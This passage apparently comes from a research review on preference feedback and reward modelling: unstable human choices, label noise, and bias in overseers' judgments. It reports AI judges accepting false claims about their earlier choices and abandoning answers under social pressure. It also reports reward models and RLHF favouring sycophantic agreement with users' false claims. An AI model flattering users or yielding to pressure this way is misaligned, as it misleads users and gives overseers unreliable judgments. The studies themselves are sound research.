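The 42 explanations that matched the swapped response are better evidence that preferences were weak, because people readily found merits in the response they had rejected. Many of the comparisons may have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Wu did not ask people to make the same choices again, which would have tested more directly whether they had stable preferences.

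Wu cites earlier experiments which suggest that a swap can change what people prefer afterwards. In some, people later favoured faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. In others, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. If a preference can change because of a false belief about an earlier choice, it was probably not very firm.

### Do AI judges do better?

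Developers also use AI models in place of people to compare responses, so Wu tested 15 models on 200 pairs each. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could see their earlier answers, so most could spot the mistake by checking.

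Wu then removed the reasons from the first answer, leaving only the label of the chosen response. Four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 52%. Another model accepted it less often, and six continued to catch nearly every false claim.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told each model which response it had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The typical model changed its answer 91% of the time. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, a judge that gives up its choice so readily when someone disagrees does not provide the stable preferences that human overseers may lack.

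### Would a developer notice bad labels?

In a third experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The measures of success included pairwise accuracy (the share of test comparisons in which a model scores the chosen response higher) and the margin (the average difference between the two responses' scores).

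The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's fell by half when 33% were wrong. Pairwise accuracy fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

This follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If overseers choose A over B 90% of the time, A's score is 2.2 higher than B's. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap falls to 1.05. But A still has the higher score, so the reward model gets this comparison right. A developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the gap had more than halved.

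A smaller gap does little harm if it only rescales the scores, so Wu also tested whether the reward models could still identify good responses. For each of 200 prompts, each model selected its highest-scoring response from up to 64 candidates, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selection. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were reversed and vanished at 50%, as expected, because reversing half the labels at random removes all the information in them. The corrupted models' scores for their own selections still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen an improvement. Because the evaluating model was trained on the same dataset, this experiment measures agreement with the original labels, not whether people would like the responses.

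The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the closest scores, the margin nearly disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps did much less damage. People are also least likely to have a firm preference in close comparisons. But an overseer with no preference would still match the original label about half the time by chance, so reversing every label in the group probably overstates the harm from random answers to close comparisons.

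### The overseer's state of mind

Time pressure and fatigue can affect how people respond to AI suggestions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could affect preference labels too, and that overseers under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation over ones that move on to practical help. The paper presents no new data to support this hypothesis.

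Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among people who moderate content or label it for safety, many of whom face disturbing material, heavy workloads and little support. Much less is known about people who compare AI responses. Some of them may also do moderation or safety labeling, and some comparisons involve subjects such as abuse or self-harm, but nobody has shown that strain changed their preference labels.

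Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how a reward model would change if strain affected overseers' choices. Suppose two responses are equally good, 20% of the labels come from overseers under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting response. That response would then win 53% of the time instead of 50%, because 0.20 × 0.15 is 0.03. The reward model would score it 0.12 higher, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the difference.

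If overseers work in teams, their shared conditions could also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 people worked in teams of 200, and the judgments of team members had a correlation of 0.1, their labels would be about as informative as those of 48 independent people. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare AI responses.

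If the hypothesis is right, overseers should prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require companies' records of who labelled what and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose looking for an unusual amount of validation in AI models' responses to people in distress. But developers might have deliberately trained a model to respond that way, so finding the pattern wouldn't show that strained overseers had caused it.

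### Many comparisons are stable

Many preference labels may still be meaningful, and even Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one response is clearly better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), researchers asked six people to compare 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the remaining disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

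People can also give stable answers when a question is well defined. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, then rate some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was 0.33 points. The test measured similarity rather than preference, but it shows that repeated ratings can vary less than those in PRISM.

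How annotators read may help identify difficult comparisons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed.

People's general views about AI may last longer than their opinions of particular responses. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants from PRISM and showed them their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier. Although most now used AI more often, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. Choice blindness is a reason to be cautious about this figure, because people may endorse almost anything presented as their own view. But these descriptions were in the participants' own words, and fewer than half edited them when given the chance. Most of the edits were small.

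A stable preference may still not be a considered one. In the same study, people gave higher ratings to conversations in which the AI was more sycophantic, flattering them or agreeing with them too readily. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100, even after accounting for response length. Someone might prefer flattery every time but decide, after thinking about it, that they don't want an AI that flatters them.

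### Is there a considered judgment to recover?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes considered judgments as those we make in conditions that favour good judgment. We can set aside judgments we make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer. By this standard, a distressed overseer's choices don't count, and neither do arbitrary choices between two greetings. A developer could then try to recover considered judgments by identifying good conditions and giving more weight to the labels people produce in them.

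But for Rawls, considered judgments are only a starting point. We compare them with general principles and revise whichever seems less convincing, until the two fit together in what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. An overseer might give an essay 70, then decide that originality should count for more than small factual errors, and raise the score to 75. The overseer had not formed that second judgment before reflecting, so no model of their trust, effort or anchoring could have recovered it beforehand.

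Estimating that score may still make sense. If the overseer would arrive at about 75 whichever considerations they thought about first, 75 is a fact about how they would judge, even before they do. But if starting with originality led them to 75 and starting with accuracy led them to 60, there would be no single considered judgment for a developer to recover. Rawls left open whether reflection leads to only one equilibrium. Researchers could test this for a particular kind of task by having people consider the same arguments in different orders and seeing whether their answers converge.

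Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that people have settled values before anyone measures them. They describe alignment as aiming at a moving target that the questions people are asked help to shape. If so, asking overseers about accuracy before they choose partly determines what they will prefer. Their preference is also influenced if the interface leaves that question out, because they may then focus on whatever stands out, such as length or tone.

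In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. Some values may also have no common scale, so an overseer may be unable to rank a kind response against a bluntly honest one. An indifferent overseer would prefer whichever response was slightly improved, but this overseer may still be unable to rank them. The labeling task requires a choice anyway, and a reward model then treats that choice as evidence about which response is worth more.

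Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For the essay grader, these could be criteria that teachers, students and the school agree on. Each overseer would then apply the criteria instead of reporting a preference. This would give overseers a clearer question, but they would still have to judge how many marks an original essay with a factual error deserves under the criteria, and the same overseer might answer differently on another day.

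## What does a reward model learn when its model of the overseer is missing or wrong?

Suppose an overseer compares two answers, A and B, and the interface marks one of them as the AI's suggestion. We can write the probability that they choose A as

P(A over B) = sigmoid(d + b × z),

where d is how much more the overseer values A than B, and b is the pull of the suggestion. The value of z is +1 if the interface suggests A and −1 if it suggests B. A standard reward model has no term for the suggestion, so it mistakes the suggestion's effect for part of the overseer's values.

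If the answers are equally good and the interface always suggests A with a pull of 1, overseers choose A 73% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0. More labels would only make this wrong estimate more precise, as when overseers favoured confident-sounding answers. If B is better by 0.5, overseers still choose A 62% of the time, so the reward model wrongly ranks A above B.

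Choosing which answer to suggest by coin toss turns this systematic error into a random one. The pull favours each answer half the time, so two equally good answers each win 50% of comparisons and the false gap disappears. But if A is actually better by 1, overseers choose it 88% of the time when the interface suggests it and 50% of the time when the interface suggests B. A then wins 69% of comparisons overall, from which a reward model infers a gap of 0.80. More data would not bring the estimate closer to 1, because the pull makes choices more variable than the model assumes. Randomly reversing labels shrank the gaps in Wu's experiment for the same reason.

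If every gap shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking of outputs stays the same, but it can change if only some gaps shrink. Suppose overseers see random suggestions when they judge accuracy but not when they judge tone. An answer that is better than another by 1 in accuracy and worse by 0.9 in tone is better overall by 0.1. A reward model that learned a difference of 0.80 in accuracy and 0.9 in tone would rank it below the other answer.

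As with the essay scores, a developer can recover both the true gap and the pull by varying the suggestion and recording which one was shown. The log odds of choosing A are 2 when the interface suggests A and 0 when it suggests B. Their average is the true gap of 1, and half their difference is the pull, also 1. If the interface always suggested A, the developer could recover only the sum of the gap and the pull. This matters in practice because an AI system would normally suggest the answer it already scores highest, and the pull would then keep adding support for that answer.

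### How a small bias grows

A reward model learns which features of a text make it more likely to be chosen, so it can apply a bias in those choices to outputs that no overseer has seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if biased labels consistently favour certain wording, the model may learn to reward the wording itself.

A reward model may need only a few labels to learn a formatting bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first trained a reward model on comparisons that contained no lists or bold text. When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, this model preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of comparisons favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Nothing else in the data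 contradicted these comparisons, and only formatting could explain them, which probably made the bias easy to learn.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, for example by padding them with redundant phrases. The model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites and any side effects would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority preference with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

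The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. The language models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disfavored the features that the models rewarded. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this comparison ignores the opposite signs of the correlations.

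The researchers looked for the source in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one of the two to use a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one to use jargon. Answers with jargon may have won because they tend to be better informed. Adding jargon to an answer doesn't make it better informed, but a reward model that has learned to reward jargon will still give it a higher score.

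Some of the difference between models and people comes from how the researchers counted preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18. A reward model that scored jargon 0.18 higher would prefer the answer with jargon in every pair where nothing else differed, so it would look far more biased than the overseers even though it had learned their preference exactly. The counting method can't explain why the models favoured features that people disliked.

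Training an AI system to produce outputs with high scores can make a small bias matter more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this training, in which

new probability of a response is proportional to old probability × exp(k × score),

where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose an AI agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With a k of 1, the AI agrees 40% of the time after training. With a k of 3, it agrees 83% of the time.

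Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

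These reward models may have learned from biased overseers to favour agreement with the user, or they may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Even if the bias came from overseers, it might not reflect their values. An overseer might like responses that support the user, or might share the user's mistaken belief and think the agreeing response is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes should be more common when the person who writes a question also judges the responses. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so by comparing such labels with labels from people who did not write the question.

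Even when most labels favour agreement, the reward model may not. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth, which is especially clear, 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the corrections' average score is about 0.1 higher than agreement's, because losing 99% of the time implies a large gap in score.

### How accurate does a model of the overseer have to be?

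A cognitive model of the overseer will still be wrong in places even after a developer adds terms for suggestions, trust and effort. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in such a model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

When overseers can choose from a continuous range of actions, a small error in the developer's model of them can provably cause a large error in the inferred judgment. For example, suppose overseers score essays to three decimal places and usually enter a score within a few points of what they think the essay deserves. But once in a thousand times, overseers who think an essay deserves 40 enter exactly 70.000. The developer doesn't know this, and infers from a 70.000 that the overseer thinks the essay deserves 70. An overseer who does think so, and whose typical error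 is 5 points, would enter exactly 70.000 only about 0.008% of the time. If both kinds of overseer are equally common, the entry is therefore about 12 times as likely to come from one who thinks the essay deserves 40. The developer's model is wrong about only one in a thousand of these overseers' entries, but the inferred judgment is off by 30 points.

The proof gives the person a quirk of this kind at every action in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, and their main result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

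average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × divergence.

The divergence measures how badly the assumed model predicts the choices of someone with the true values. The number c is larger when different values lead to more clearly different choices. In the example where the interface always suggests A, suppose the developer knows that the true gap is between −1 and 1. If their model leaves out a pull of 1, the formula limits the error to about 1.5, and the actual error is 1. If the pull is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.64 and the actual error to 0.5.

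The main condition, log-concavity, fails if an action becomes less likely as a person cares more about something, then more likely again as they care even more. For example, an overseer who doesn't care about accuracy may leave a draft unedited, one who cares somewhat may fix it, and one who cares a great deal may leave it unedited because they have decided to write their own. An unedited draft then fits two very different levels of concern for accuracy, and a small modelling error can lead the developer to pick the wrong one.

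Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulations and with recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually mixed in an imitation of how these people played. As the share of imitation rose, the model gave more accurate inferences about where the players were trying to land. But the experiment was designed so that every change brought the model closer to how the players behaved, which isn't guaranteed when someone tries to improve a cognitive model by adding one bias at a time.

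### Which errors are harmless?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the model of the person leave the conclusions intact. It proves that a method which assumes people always choose the best option is not robust to any error in that assumption. A method that assumes people are noisily rational still identifies the best behaviour as long as people choose the best option more often than any other. But the only error that is sure to leave the whole ranking intact is a wrong value for β, the person's reliability.

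Suppose an overseer thinks an essay deserves 60 and considers 70 a better score than the AI's 80. They enter 60 in 60% of cases and 70 in 15%, and leave the 80 in 25% because that takes no effort. The noisily rational model correctly ranks 60 highest, but ranks 80 above 70. This does no harm if the AI learns to propose 60, but if it has to choose between 70 and 80, it will choose 80, the worse score.

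Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic result in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They proved that people with opposite rankings can behave almost identically under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with values. For example, an overseer who values A at 10.01 and B at 10 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite values chooses it 49.75% of the time. A model that is off by half a percentage point could confuse the two. The mistake does little harm if the overseer is nearly indifferent, but an overseer who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly would produce the same figures, and for them the mistake would be serious.

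They also proved that an arbitrarily small error in how much a person discounts the future can cause a large error in the inferred values. Suppose an option costs 1,000 now and returns 1,111 one step later. Someone who counts the later return at 90% of its value is indifferent to the option, but someone who counts it at 91% gains 11. A developer who wrongly assumed 90% would have to attribute the second person's eagerness to some other value worth 11, which could outweigh everything else that person cares about.

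This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that a small error about discounting causes only a small error in the inferred values. Much of the difference arises because Hong and colleagues limit how large rewards can be and assume that only one set of values fits the data best. If no reward could exceed 10, an option might lose 9 and later gain 10, and the same error about discounting would change its value by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate object that several sets of values usually fit equally well. They also object to measuring error as the distance between two sets of numbers, because two sets can be close and still produce opposite rankings.

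The discounting result doesn't apply when an overseer makes a single choice between two finished answers, because that choice has no later steps to discount. It matters more when overseers supervise an AI agent through a long task.

### When biased choices reveal more

*Human irrationality*, the source of the example about an optimist near a dangerous hole, also shows that a reward model can learn more from an overseer who makes random errors than from one who makes none, if it accounts for the errors correctly. An overseer who never makes mistakes chooses A over B every time, whether A is better by 1 or by 5. One who fits the Bradley-Terry model chooses A 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the reward model can estimate the gap from repeated choices.

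In their paper, Chan, Critch and Dragan also simulated drivers merging into traffic. Each driver had one of four sets of preferences, and an observer tried to infer each driver's set from the route. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so the observer gave their true preferences a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The routes of these three-step planners raised the probability to about 50%.

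The observer in this test knew how far ahead each driver planned. In other simulations, Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisily rational. Its inferences could then be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

### When a crude model beats none

In the example where the interface always suggests A, a reward model that ignores the suggestion learns d + b, so its error is b. If the developer guesses that the pull is g and subtracts it, the error becomes b − g. Subtracting the guess therefore makes the error smaller whenever the guess is in the right direction and less than twice the true pull. If the true pull is 1, any guess between 0 and 2 is better than none.

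A guess in this range can change the conclusion. Suppose B is better by 1 but the pull towards A is 2, so overseers choose A 73% of the time. The developer thinks that either answer is equally likely to be better by 1, and then sees overseers choose A in 7 of 10 comparisons:

| Pull the developer assumes | Probability they give to B being better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 (correct) | 97% |
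| 3 | 99% |

Ignoring the pull is worse here than collecting no labels, because without labels the probability would have stayed at 50%. Assuming half the true pull is enough to favour the right answer. But if there were no pull and A really were better, seven choices out of ten for A would be a typical result, and a developer who assumed a pull of 2 would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

In simulations, Chan and colleagues similarly found that an observer who knew what kind of bias a person had but misjudged its strength often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. For short-sighted people, even the wrong mathematical description of short-sightedness was better than none.

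Correcting for one bias can make a reward model less accurate if another bias was cancelling it out. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a suggestion raises the log odds of choosing A by 1. A is also longer, and overseers' reluctance to read it lowers those log odds by 1. They choose each answer half the time, and a plain reward model correctly learns a gap of 0. A developer who corrects only for the suggestion gets a gap of −1. Their model of the overseers includes a real bias that the plain model omits, but it predicts these overseers' choices less well, and the limit that Hong and colleagues proved depends on those predictions.

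*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested a crude model of the overseer on a much larger scale. It used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, each with a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated overseers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. No single value of β can correct for this, because changing β rescales the gap between the two answers' rewards without reversing it.

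The researchers therefore had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and gave suspect labels a lower β. With three biased labels for every sound one, the sound answer gets the higher score only if the β for its labels is more than three times the β for the biased labels. The language model identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. An AI trained with the adjusted β values gave the sound answer to 67.6% of new questions, up from 42.4% before training. With a fixed β, training reduced that share to about 1.8%.

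The benefit depended on how well the language model recognized each bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, the AI's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which it did little better than guessing, the adjustment made almost no difference and did no harm. The researchers had tested the language model on 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its judgments for the types on which it tended to pick the wrong answer as biased. Without known answers, a developer could not make this check, and might give less weight to the overseers who had judged well.

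## How can feedback be collected and modelled so that values can be recovered?

Horter and colleagues could check their estimates of bias because they had some examples with known answers. An ordinary log of corrections has nothing to check against, but developers can design the review process to supply more information about the overseer:

| Measure | What it can show | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
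| Ask for a judgment before showing the AI's suggestion | The overseer's starting view | Takes longer, and overseers may then ignore good suggestions |
| Choose suggestions at random | How strongly suggestions pull | Takes many labels, and overseers see some poor suggestions |
| Include items with known answers | Skill, and whether the overseer trusts the AI too much | Someone has to establish the answers, and questions of value have few |
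| Repeat or reword items | Whether a preference is stable | Uses up labels, and people may remember their first answer |
| Ask what the overseer thinks the AI did | False beliefs | Takes longer, and the question may change what the overseer notices |

If overseers record their own score before seeing the AI's, their starting view is known. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models how people predict whether patients have diabetes with different kinds of AI help. The model assumes that each person gives their own weights to the details of a case. When people see the AI's prediction immediately, the model has to assume that they would have judged the case as an average person does. When they answer first, the model can rule out any weights that would have led to a different answer.

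Answering first may also change how people use the AI. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that delayed suggestions can make people rely less on bad advice, though they may also make people ignore more good advice. Suppose the essay grader is accurate enough that the overseer's considered judgment would be 70. If the overseer has already committed to 60 and won't move, the developer learns their starting view but not their considered judgment. Developers can limit this problem by asking for unaided judgments on only a sample of items, as Tejeda and colleagues did with a quarter of their images. They then learn how often an overseer switches, but not what the overseer first thought about the other items.

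*Random suggestions.* Varying the suggestion lets a developer separate its pull from the overseer's preference, but a precise estimate takes a lot of data. If two answers are equally good and the pull is 1, estimating the pull to within 0.2 either way takes about 500 labels. Labels from different pairs of answers can be pooled to reach this total only if the pull is the same for every pair. Poor suggestions may also reduce overseers' trust, which would make the measured pull weaker than usual.

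Tests with known answers can exclude a large share of overseers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) removed 19 of 49 people from one experiment and 33 of 60 from another for doing badly on questions about the task or preferring an obviously disastrous outcome. Such easy tests catch people who are confused or inattentive, but they don't show who judges difficult cases well.

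Repeating even a few items, as in the small three-day test, can help a developer see that not every label is a settled preference. Wu recommends consistency checks for this reason. Wu also suggests measuring how well people's confidence matches their reliability, and having them state their criteria before they choose. The choice blindness experiments did not test whether any of these measures helps.

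Developers can ask overseers what they believe, but the answers may not be enough to calculate values. Dandekar and colleagues' question about a self-driving car's skills showed which group thought the car safer, but not the probabilities needed for the calculation. Reported probabilities can also lag behind events, as they did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Asking can also change the feedback. If a developer asks whether the robot hand is touching the ball, the overseer may notice a gap between them that they would have missed. Their feedback then improves, but it no longer shows what overseers who weren't asked believed.

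### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the model, rather than making the model fit people better. Participants watched a van move around a grid and compared pairs of short paths. The van lost one or two points for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught all participants these values before asking for their preferences.

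A person can judge a path by the points it has earned so far or by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one path earns −1 and leaves the van able to earn at most 40 more, while another from the same starting point earns −3 and leaves it able to earn at most 46 more. Someone who counts points so far prefers the first path by 2, while someone who judges by regret prefers the second by 4, because the best possible final scores are 39 and 43. A developer who assumed the wrong rule would have to attribute the choice to a value the person doesn't hold.

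The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other. First, they displayed each path's points or regret on the screen. Doing this in practice would require already knowing the overseer's values, so they treated this experiment as a proof of concept. Second, they trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise with feedback. Third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up, they trained people on the van game, then tested them on a space game with different values.

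The table shows how often choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered towards that rule:

| Intervention | People per group | Points so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train, test on the same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train, test on a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
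| Change the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers had a significant effect for both rules, and so did training people on the same game. When people moved to a new game, training worked only for the points-so-far rule. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and people in that group reported more difficulty focusing. Changing the question had a smaller effect, significant only for the points-so-far rule.

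Wording can also have unintended effects. The researchers tested another version of the van game, in which tunnels moved the van to a random place, with ten people per group. They wrote a question to favour a third rule, which also counts the luck of where the van ends up, but the question significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

Some of these results are weaker than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated every choice as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike. If their correlation were 0.1, the 500 choices made by ten people would be about as informative as 85 independent ones. The rise from 54% to 76% would still be convincing, but the rise from 69% to 75% could easily be due to chance. In the same-game experiment, the researchers also excluded nine of 19 people from each of two groups but only one of 11 from the group trained on regret. The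 remaining groups may therefore have differed in ability.

Getting people to follow a rule more closely improved what a reward model learned from them in most of the experiments. But when people were trained on the same game to choose by points so far, the inferred rewards led to worse play than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the rule. If both paths have three moves, adding a point to the value of every move raises both totals by three, so choices between them can't show whether moving gains or loses points. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a shorter path that could have shown this. An AI that learns that moving gains points may never go to the destination.

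Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that teaching people how to answer does not defeat the purpose of asking them, because their interventions leave a person's values unchanged and affect only how the person turns those values into choices. They add that no method of asking is neutral, citing experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgments because they believed their answers would train an AI.

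The experiments can't fully test this reply, because the researchers assigned the values and participants had no reason to defend their own. The experiments did address a different worry, that the interventions had simply taught people the point values better. If that were so, one group's choices should have fitted both rules best, but in the three main experiments each group's choices fitted its own rule best.

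People will also follow a rule that they only partly accept. After the same-game training, those taught to count points so far rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. Yet in both groups, about three quarters of choices matched the rule they had been taught. This is harmless if the developer treats each choice as an answer to the question "Which path has earned more so far?", but not if overseers are trained to disregard something they care about. For example, if a developer trains essay graders to compare only accuracy, their choices will no longer show how much they value originality.

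Developers could test whether training changes only how people express their values by teaching separate groups different rules for judging, then inferring each group's values using the rule it learned. If so, the inferred values should agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting such datasets for another reason, that each can supply information the others lack. For example, judgments based on outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

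### Estimating who is reliable

Developers can also keep collecting ordinary labels and try to work out which ones are reliable. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate both which answer in each comparison is better, if either is, and how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. They use expectation-maximization, an algorithm that uses the current estimates of annotator reliability to work out which answers are probably better, then uses those results to update the reliability estimates, repeating both steps until the estimates settle.

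Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, one who is right 90% of the time chooses B, and there are no ties. The probability of these choices is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is now an 80% chance that B is better, even though most of the annotators chose A. The method also gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

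Huang and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 comparisons labelled by 227 annotators. On two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with GPT-4's, it raised a Llama model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the comparisons that annotators were least confident about raised the win rates less, to 36.1% and 45.2%. Across other models, datasets and training methods, the effect of the full method ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 20. The biggest gain was for a model that ordinary training had made much worse. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the same algorithm to estimate how likely each label is to be correct, and gives less weight to labels that are more likely to be wrong.

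Both methods can reduce the influence of an annotator who makes unusual mistakes, but not that of a bias most annotators share. If four annotators always choose the more confident answer and a fifth checks the facts, the four will look reliable because they agree with each other, and the fifth will look careless whenever the confident answer is wrong.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead proposes modelling what annotators know and how well they can judge. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely their feedback is expected to match their unobserved true preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods. This approach could correct a bias that annotators share, but the developer would need other evidence of where the annotators'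 judgment fails, such as items with known answers.

### Learning a range of values

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the overseer's identity, their instructions or a bias.

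They give the example of an AI that advises students on college admissions and could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. But if every user chooses the answer that is better for them, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and a standard reward model scores it 1.4 lower than the answer that leaves it out.

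If the low-income students gained only 2, mentioning the grant would do harm on average (−0.4), but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the ranking of outputs by average value from comparisons alone, however many comparisons are collected.

Their own method gives each output a distribution of possible values instead of one score. This distribution is latent, and they fit it by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. In one version, it is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

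P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, overseers choose A 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time when both are 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the labels were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, without telling the model which were which. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in value when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop showed that the data lacked information that had affected the labels.

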